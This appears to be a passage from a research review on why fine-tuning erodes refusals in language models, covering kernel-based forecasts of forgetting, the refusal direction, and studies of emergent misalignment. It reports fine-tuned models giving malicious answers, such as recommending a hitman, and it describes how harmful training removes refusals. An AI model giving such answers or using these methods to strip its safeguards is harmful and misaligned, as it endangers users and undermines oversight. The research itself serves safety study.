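R can be large even if the kernel is fixed. Suppose a model has one weight, which equals both the old margin and the output on a new example, and trains on that example with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.05. Moving the weight by 0.1 immediately changes the margin by 0.1, but each training step removes 5% of the remaining change, so only 0.013 is left after 40 steps. The response coefficient falls from 1 to 0.13, although the margin's gradient stays constant.

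On the facts that violated the simplified bound, the final margin varied between test runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount, compared with 1.6 times on facts with R below a. In a linear model with squared loss and no gradient cap, the approximation would be exact for changes of any size along the eight directions. Some of the extra variation may come from movement in other directions, which the approximation ignores. But this alone would not explain why the violations occurred where R was large, so the training dynamics were probably far from linear.

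A nonlinear response is not by itself evidence of feature learning, because cross-entropy, the gradient cap and a change in which wrong answer is strongest can all produce one while the kernel stays fixed. A more direct test would move the weights slightly along chosen directions at different steps of the run and measure the margin before any further training. This gives the margin's gradient along those directions, which should stay constant during the run for any given pair of answers if the kernel is fixed.

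The result also depended on the optimizer. With SGD, doubling a small weight change roughly doubled the response throughout the run, but with Adam this held for only about ten steps. Adam's rescaling could break the proportionality without any change in the kernel. Qi and colleagues' five-step Llama run is within the ten-step limit, but most experiments on safety erosion are longer.

### Ranking what a model will forget

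Predicting which examples a model will forget is easier than predicting a probability. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected one wrong answer at a time in BART0 and FLAN-T5, two families of language models, and predicted which previously correct answers would become wrong. One of their forecasts uses the kernel formula

change in f(old) = K(old, new) K(new, new)⁻¹ × change in f(new)

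where f is the list of token scores. In one case, FLAN-T5 had correctly called two questions about losing weight "duplicates", with a lead of 0.07 over "not". Correcting an answer about public relations lowered the two scores by 0.40 and 0.26, which put "not" ahead by 0.07. A weak interaction between unrelated examples was enough because the original margin was so small.

To avoid computing the full kernel, they used only the similarity of the final hidden states, which gives the exact kernel if training changes only the output layer. The table shows results for the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model. F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of forgotten examples that the method predicted with the share of its predictions of forgetting that were correct.

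| Forecast | Output layer only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer kernel | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| How often past corrections had broken each example | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Classifier trained on past forgetting | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |

The kernel forecast matched the trained classifier when its kernel was exact, but did far worse with LoRA and full fine-tuning. The forecast left out every gradient below the output layer, so it was wrong from the start for these two methods. Its errors therefore do not show that the kernel changed during training.

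Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, computed gradients for a whole model, OLMo-1B. They fine-tuned it on 85 tasks and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on about 140,000 passages of pre-training text. The inner product of the loss gradients on the new task and the pre-training passage had a correlation of only 0.06 with forgetting. Even the inner product of the passage's gradient with the actual weight change was almost uncorrelated with forgetting.

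These results are weaker evidence against first-order accounts than they appear, because the measure predicts changes in the loss, which is curved even if the outputs are linear in the weights. Well-learned texts have small average loss gradients, so their forgetting depends mostly on the squared drift, which a gradient of the loss does not capture. The random projection used to compress the gradients also adds noise. The ranking by He and colleagues avoided part of the problem with loss gradients because it compared compliance with refusal, and the margin between two answers can fall even if neither is at a minimum of its loss.

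Jin and Ren found that multiplying one number for each task by one number for each passage explained more than half of the variance in forgetting. Some passages are therefore easy to forget whatever the new task is. After fine-tuning OLMo-7B-Instruct, they measured forgetting on 30 examples and predicted it on the rest with an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A model that added one number for the task to one for the example reached 55.8, so most of the success came from how much forgetting each task causes overall and how easily each example is forgotten.

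How well the base model predicts each example takes little compute to measure at the start of a run, and it does seem to identify the examples most prone to forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry text. The model forgot most on the instruction examples that the base model, before instruction training, had predicted worst. Among examples that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well, it forgot those familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others.

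Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found a similar pattern across benchmarks. The more a skill had improved during post-training, the more it declined when they fine-tuned the model on new documents, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the improvement and the decline are both calculated from the score between post-training and fine-tuning, so an error in that score raises or lowers both. Models learn to refuse mostly during post-training, so both results suggest that refusals are more easily lost than ordinary knowledge.

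### Divergence on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose predicting forgetting from the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task, which requires no old data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to label digits as odd or even. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting about clothing, across both supervised training and reinforcement learning. For a three-billion-parameter language model, it explained 71%.

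The best evidence that the divergence affects forgetting is an experiment on the digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of training labels were fully correct. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the least change from the original predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels.

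A fixed kernel could explain this result. In a linearized model trained by plain gradient descent, Jin and Ren's formula extends to whole datasets. Its kernel matrices depend on the starting model and the inputs, but not on the labels or rewards used in training. A run that changes the model's outputs less on the new inputs will therefore usually change them less on the old inputs. This relationship should hold best when the runs use the same prompts, as they did when Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods. Different prompts change the matrices, and if the gradients on the old and new inputs are perpendicular, even a large divergence on the new inputs causes no forgetting.

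Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. The size of the parameter change, weighted by the Fisher matrix for the old task, explained only 58% of the variance in forgetting on the clothing pictures, whereas a similar quantity almost perfectly matched the loss of alignment in the runs by Batra and colleagues. The small network's parameters may have changed too much for a local measure to work, although using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, a common shortcut, would also weaken the match.

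Padmanabhan and colleagues retested the predictor on two chat models. They correlated the divergence on the training documents with the declines in instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH).

| Model and training documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
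| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses only six fine-tuned models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. None of these results therefore clearly supports or refutes the predictor. Training on the biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation to explain. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless assumes the relationship in a proof about forgetting.

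The divergence on old data has a much firmer link to forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fitted the old task exactly, the rise in its cross-entropy loss on the old data equals the average KL divergence on that data. But computing this divergence requires a trained model, so it can measure forgetting but not forecast it. The divergence on the new task also requires a trained model, though a developer can monitor it during the run and stop early.

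### The same test on refusals

None of these studies forecast refusal margins over a complete run. Su and Zhang's bound would also be only a partial solution. For facts that survive the reference run, it gives an upper limit on the probability that a different batch order would change the outcome. It does not apply to margins that have already fallen below zero, and fine-tuning on harmful answers can push most refusal margins below zero whatever the order. The bound is better suited to harmless data, when refusals survive one run and a developer wants to know whether they would survive another with a different batch order.

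Testing whether the starting kernel predicts forgetting requires forecasting the whole run. One would first compute the refusal margins and their gradients for a few hundred harmful requests, using several compliant openings and some later positions in the answer. One would then simulate the linearized model with the planned run's data, batch order and optimizer to predict every margin at every step. Finally, one would train the actual model, record its margins and recompute the gradients at intervals. Repeating the test with both SGD and Adam, and with both harmful and harmless data, would show where the forecast fails.

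The forecast should outperform a simple baseline that lowers every margin by the same average amount. Refusals to different requests are so similar that their margins may fall together, in which case even a poor forecast could correlate highly with the results over time.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Predicted and actual margins agree until refusals disappear, and the gradients barely change. | A fixed kernel explains safety erosion in that run. |
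| All margins fall by the same multiple of the predicted amount. | The kernel probably grew or shrank uniformly. It can rank requests by risk but cannot predict when refusals will fail. |
| The forecast fails, but the starting margin gradients give the right answer when multiplied by the actual weight change. | The gradients of the new data changed, so training moved the weights along an unexpected path. |
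| The forecast fails even with the actual weight change, and the margin gradients have changed. | The model changed the features that its refusals depend on, and the starting kernel no longer describes them. |

The point at which the forecast fails also matters. If it stays accurate until most margins have fallen below zero, a fixed kernel explains the loss of refusals, even if the model learns new features later. If it fails while the margins are still high, the kernel explains only the first signs of damage.

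*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) includes a one-step version of such a test. It uses rank correlation to compare first-order predictions of margin changes with the actual changes after a single update, then restores the original weights. A high correlation would show only that the predictions are locally accurate, and Su and Zhang's approximation was also locally accurate when its forecasts failed.

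## Whether small safety-eroding runs change internal representations

A model's outputs do not show whether fine-tuning changed its features, so several groups have examined models' internals during training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language whose structure they knew exactly. Their model stopped producing certain patterns long before it lost its internal representation of them.

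### Deleted rules in an artificial grammar

Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights for a million steps on a language generated by rules. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, other rules replace each of those, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. Every symbol has six rules, each producing a different pair, and the six pairs act as synonyms. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only the remaining rules.

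In the text the model generated, the deleted rules' share of the rules used soon fell from half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. The time this took at level ℓ was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

To test whether the representation had changed, Luo and colleagues replaced one rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's final hidden states on the two versions. The same token should follow both versions, and the pre-trained model represented them almost identically. After the model stopped generating the deleted rules, this similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 and fell only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next.

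The loss of behaviour and the loss of representation have different causes. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient. With learning rate η, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, while random noise moves them by about η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore let a steady push have the same effect in a third as many steps, and accumulated noise in a ninth as many. The loss of behaviour scaled with the learning rate as expected for a steady push, and the loss of representation scaled as expected for noise. A strong enough pull towards the pre-trained weights preserved the representations, but the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

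In a more realistic experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after about step 100. When they retrained it on both languages before this deterioration, it recovered its French almost at once. After 1,000 or more steps of English, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. They also tested code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to use a single formatting style, and found a similar separation between changes in output and changes in representations only in limited cases.

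If refusals behave like the deleted rules, a run of five or ten steps would suppress them without destroying the representations behind them. But many experiments on safety erosion last longer than 100 steps, although they use much larger models and different learning rates. The grammar experiment also only narrowed the training data, whereas fine-tuning on harmful answers trains the model to give responses that it previously avoided.

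### Intact representations without a fixed kernel

Luo and colleagues also tested the kernel account directly. They linearized the pre-trained transformer, trained the linearized model with Adam on the same restricted data, and compared the two models over 100,000 steps. Deleted rules at the bottom level began to disappear at the same time in both. At the three higher levels, the linearized model was slower than the real one.

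A forecast from the starting gradients would therefore have predicted that the behaviour would be lost more slowly than it was at most levels, even though the probes showed that the representations were intact. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's features must have adapted. This is in tension with their explanation of the fast phase, which treats the features as fixed. They describe why their timing formula works above the bottom level as an open problem.

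The design of the probes may resolve the tension. The similarity measure compares two inputs at the same point in training, not a hidden state with its own starting value. If fine-tuning shifted the representations of kept and deleted synonyms in the same way, the measure would stay at 1 even though both had changed. A value of 1 therefore shows that the model still treats the synonyms alike, but not that its features are unchanged.

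The linearized model may have matched the real one at the bottom level because a linear readout of existing features is enough to make that change. It therefore matters whether refusals resemble the bottom level or the higher ones. A refusal depends on the meaning of a whole request, which suggests a higher level, but there is evidence that models represent the decision to refuse linearly.

### The refusal direction

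In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the space of hidden activations that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

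Fine-tuning could therefore remove refusals in at least two ways without creating a new feature. It could reduce how strongly harmful requests activate the existing direction, or it could change how later layers respond to that direction. Researchers can also track how the direction changes during training by estimating it before and after a run and measuring the angle between the two estimates.

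*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on harmful code-generation data lowered their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Directions related to harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4 degrees from their orientation in the original model. With a defence called SafeHold, they turned by only 20.4 degrees, and the models kept much more of their tendency to refuse.

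This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning can change internal representations substantially, but weaker evidence that it creates new features. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests also turns when the model combines existing features in new proportions. For example, harmful requests might originally differ from harmless ones only along feature A. If they later differ by 0.58 along A and 0.81 along an existing, perpendicular feature B, the direction has turned by about 54 degrees without any new feature.

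### What benign fine-tuning leaves in place

*When Safety Routing Breaks* examines much milder training data. Its main internal analysis used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had extra training on about 10,000 refusals and complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for about 25 steps, the model complied with 59.6% of those requests.

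The paper uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the hidden state after each layer to find which tokens that state favours. Before fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens overtook those of compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher. The paper concludes that the model still represents the request as harmful and that fine-tuning disrupts the "routing" from this representation to a refusal.

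That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper did not train a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. High scores for refusing tokens would indicate recognition of harm only if they were higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The other two arguments for preserved representations concern how easily refusals return:

- Ten safety examples were enough to bring the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after the 100-example run. Fast relearning is what Luo and colleagues saw while representations were intact, but a comparison with a model that never had safety training would show how much of the speed comes from preserved representations.
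- Starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Yet a refusing opening had a similar effect on the base version of Llama-2-7B in the experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, and that model had no safety training to preserve.

The paper also reports copying hidden states from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the response begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying tokens, and the paper takes this as evidence that the last layer is the main cause of the failure. But only a normalization step and the output weights come after that layer, and if fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, the copy would have restored 100% of the margin wherever in the network the damage occurred.

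Copying states at earlier layers restored less of the margin, so the computation in later layers must also have been different. This does not locate the changed weights precisely, because the later layers also read from other positions in the prompt, whose states still came from the fine-tuned model.

The same model's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test also fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after the 100-example run, although the corresponding drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was only five points. Some of the Llama drop could reflect changes in answer format, but the drop makes it harder to treat the run as a small change confined to safety.

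The paper's Fisher measurements come closest to measuring the kernel on harmful prompts. In one module of the last layer, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix grew 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question control. The drop in the probability of refusing could explain that growth even if the score gradients stayed fixed. But the eigenvalues fell in the middle layers, whereas a change in probabilities alone would tend to raise them in every layer. The score gradients therefore probably changed too, unless the balance among the many tokens of a refusal shifted.

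### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed studies of internal change concern a different kind of safety failure, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated, harmless questions, up from none before fine-tuning. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it recommended hiring a hitman. For GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%.

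Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals, and its mechanism may differ too, but both raise the question of whether a narrow fine-tuning run builds new features.

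Misalignment developed gradually in at least one model. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. The log-probability of misaligned answers changed quickly at first, whether the model was trained on secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps the two runs diverged, and the log-probability kept rising steadily in the insecure-code run. Misalignment was also stronger when the test questions resembled the training data in format. A kernel account would predict this, because prompts with the same format tend to have more similar gradients.

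### Abrupt changes and shared directions

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sudden internal change. They produced emergent misalignment with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40% according to Betley and colleagues. In one set-up, they trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

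Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this set-up with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the financial advice. Following Turner and colleagues, they measured how sharply the training path turns by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before each checkpoint with its movement over the next five. The path turned suddenly near step 200 of the first round of bad advice. The turn did not reappear when they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, and they found no match between the turn and the rate of misaligned answers. However, the misalignment scores they cite here come from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, while the turn occurred in the rank-1 run. The replication casts doubt on the turn as a general sign of misalignment, but less than they suggest.

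Even a reliable turn in the training path would not prove that the model had learned a new feature, because a linear model's path also turns once training has removed the errors that dominated at the start. LoRA adds another cause of turning. It multiplies two trainable matrices, so the adapter's direction can change quickly even if the network's output is exactly linear in the full weight matrix that the adapter modifies.

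Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a common direction in the activations of misaligned models and, according to Rao and colleagues, found that models fine-tuned in different ways converged on similar directions. Betley and colleagues add that removing such a direction can suppress the misaligned behaviour, so it has a causal role. This convergence is easier to explain if the direction already existed in the starting model and fine-tuning on each dataset made the model use it more. The convergence does not rule out feature learning, since runs that start from the same weights could also learn the same new feature.

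### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the relevant features already existed. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. This network learned a dictionary of 2.1 million directions, or features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts. Strengthening some of these features in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and weakening them in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The most important of the ten features with the strongest effect was one they call the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text responds mainly to quotations from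 morally questionable characters. Its change in activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* extends this work to features with the opposite effect.

The experiment on the original model is the best evidence that emergent misalignment makes greater use of existing features. The toxic persona feature had a recognizable meaning before fine-tuning, and the later layers could already turn it into harmful answers. But the dictionary came from pre-training data, so the method was unlikely to find a feature that fine-tuning created. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues expected the representations to remain similar after such brief training, and said that longer runs might need other tools. An autoencoder trained on activations from both the original and fine-tuned models could show whether any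 important directions are new.

The toxic persona feature's activation also rose substantially when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. As with refusal margins, a gradual internal change can produce a sudden change in evaluation results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in Qwen3.5-9B. When the model reasoned before answering, a measure of self-interest changed by at most about two points until 90% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, when it changed by about nine. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models drifted steadily as the harmful share increased, and so did measurements of their internal state.

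Misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1% with 35 steps of training on secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health advice. This suggests that the insecure-code training had mostly changed how strongly the model used features it still had. However, Rao and colleagues found that answer length can confound such results. In their experiments, good advice seemed to realign the model within 40 examples and protect it against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent protection disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

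### Why activations and gradients can disagree

The kernel account requires output gradients to stay nearly fixed but allows activations to change, and a small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and the refusal margin is its inner product with a fixed readout whose entries are each 1/64 or −1/64. If training shifts every entry of the state by 0.05 in the direction opposite to the sign of its readout entry, the margin falls by 4,096 × 0.05/64 = 3.2. A margin of 3 becomes −0.2, and if the response has only two possible openings, the chance of refusal falls from 95% to 45%.

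The hidden state itself rotates by only about 3 degrees. If another prompt's state has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with this one and shifts in the same way, their inner product changes by less than 1%. In the decomposition by Ren and colleagues, these inner products form one part of the kernel, and the other part can be equally stable. A probe along the readout would therefore show a large change in the representation, even though a fixed kernel still predicted the loss of refusals.

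Large rotations are also ambiguous, because if training rotated all the hidden states and the readout together, the inner products between states would stay the same.

The kernel can also change while the representation stays intact, as may have happened at the higher levels of the grammar. Consider a model with two weights, v and w, and output vwx, where wx is the hidden activation. When v, w and x all equal 1, the gradient with respect to v and w is (1, 1), and the kernel of the input with itself is 2. Raising only v to 2 leaves the hidden activation unchanged, but the gradient becomes (1, 2) and the kernel becomes 5. An intact representation therefore does not prove that the kernel is fixed.

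Fine-tuning can change the kernel without creating a new feature. A model can come to use an existing feature so much more that its gradients change, and the starting kernel then no longer describes training accurately. The persona experiments therefore support the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing features, but they do not establish that it is lazy.

### The measurement that would decide

The most direct test is to measure the kernel between harmful prompts and the fine-tuning data while refusals are disappearing. Each kernel entry is the inner product of a refusal margin's gradient and a training example's score gradient, computed at the start of fine-tuning and at several points before most margins reach zero.

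None of the studies discussed here made this measurement during a safety-eroding run, though several made part of it. Luo and colleagues tested the kernel's predictions over a long run by comparing a transformer with its linearization, but they used an artificial grammar. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports Fisher measurements on harmful prompts but does not include the new data. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured a stable kernel pattern in chat models and interpret it as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies existing feature directions instead of learning new ones. Their inputs came from domains such as law and finance, so the same measurement on harmful prompts could give a different result.
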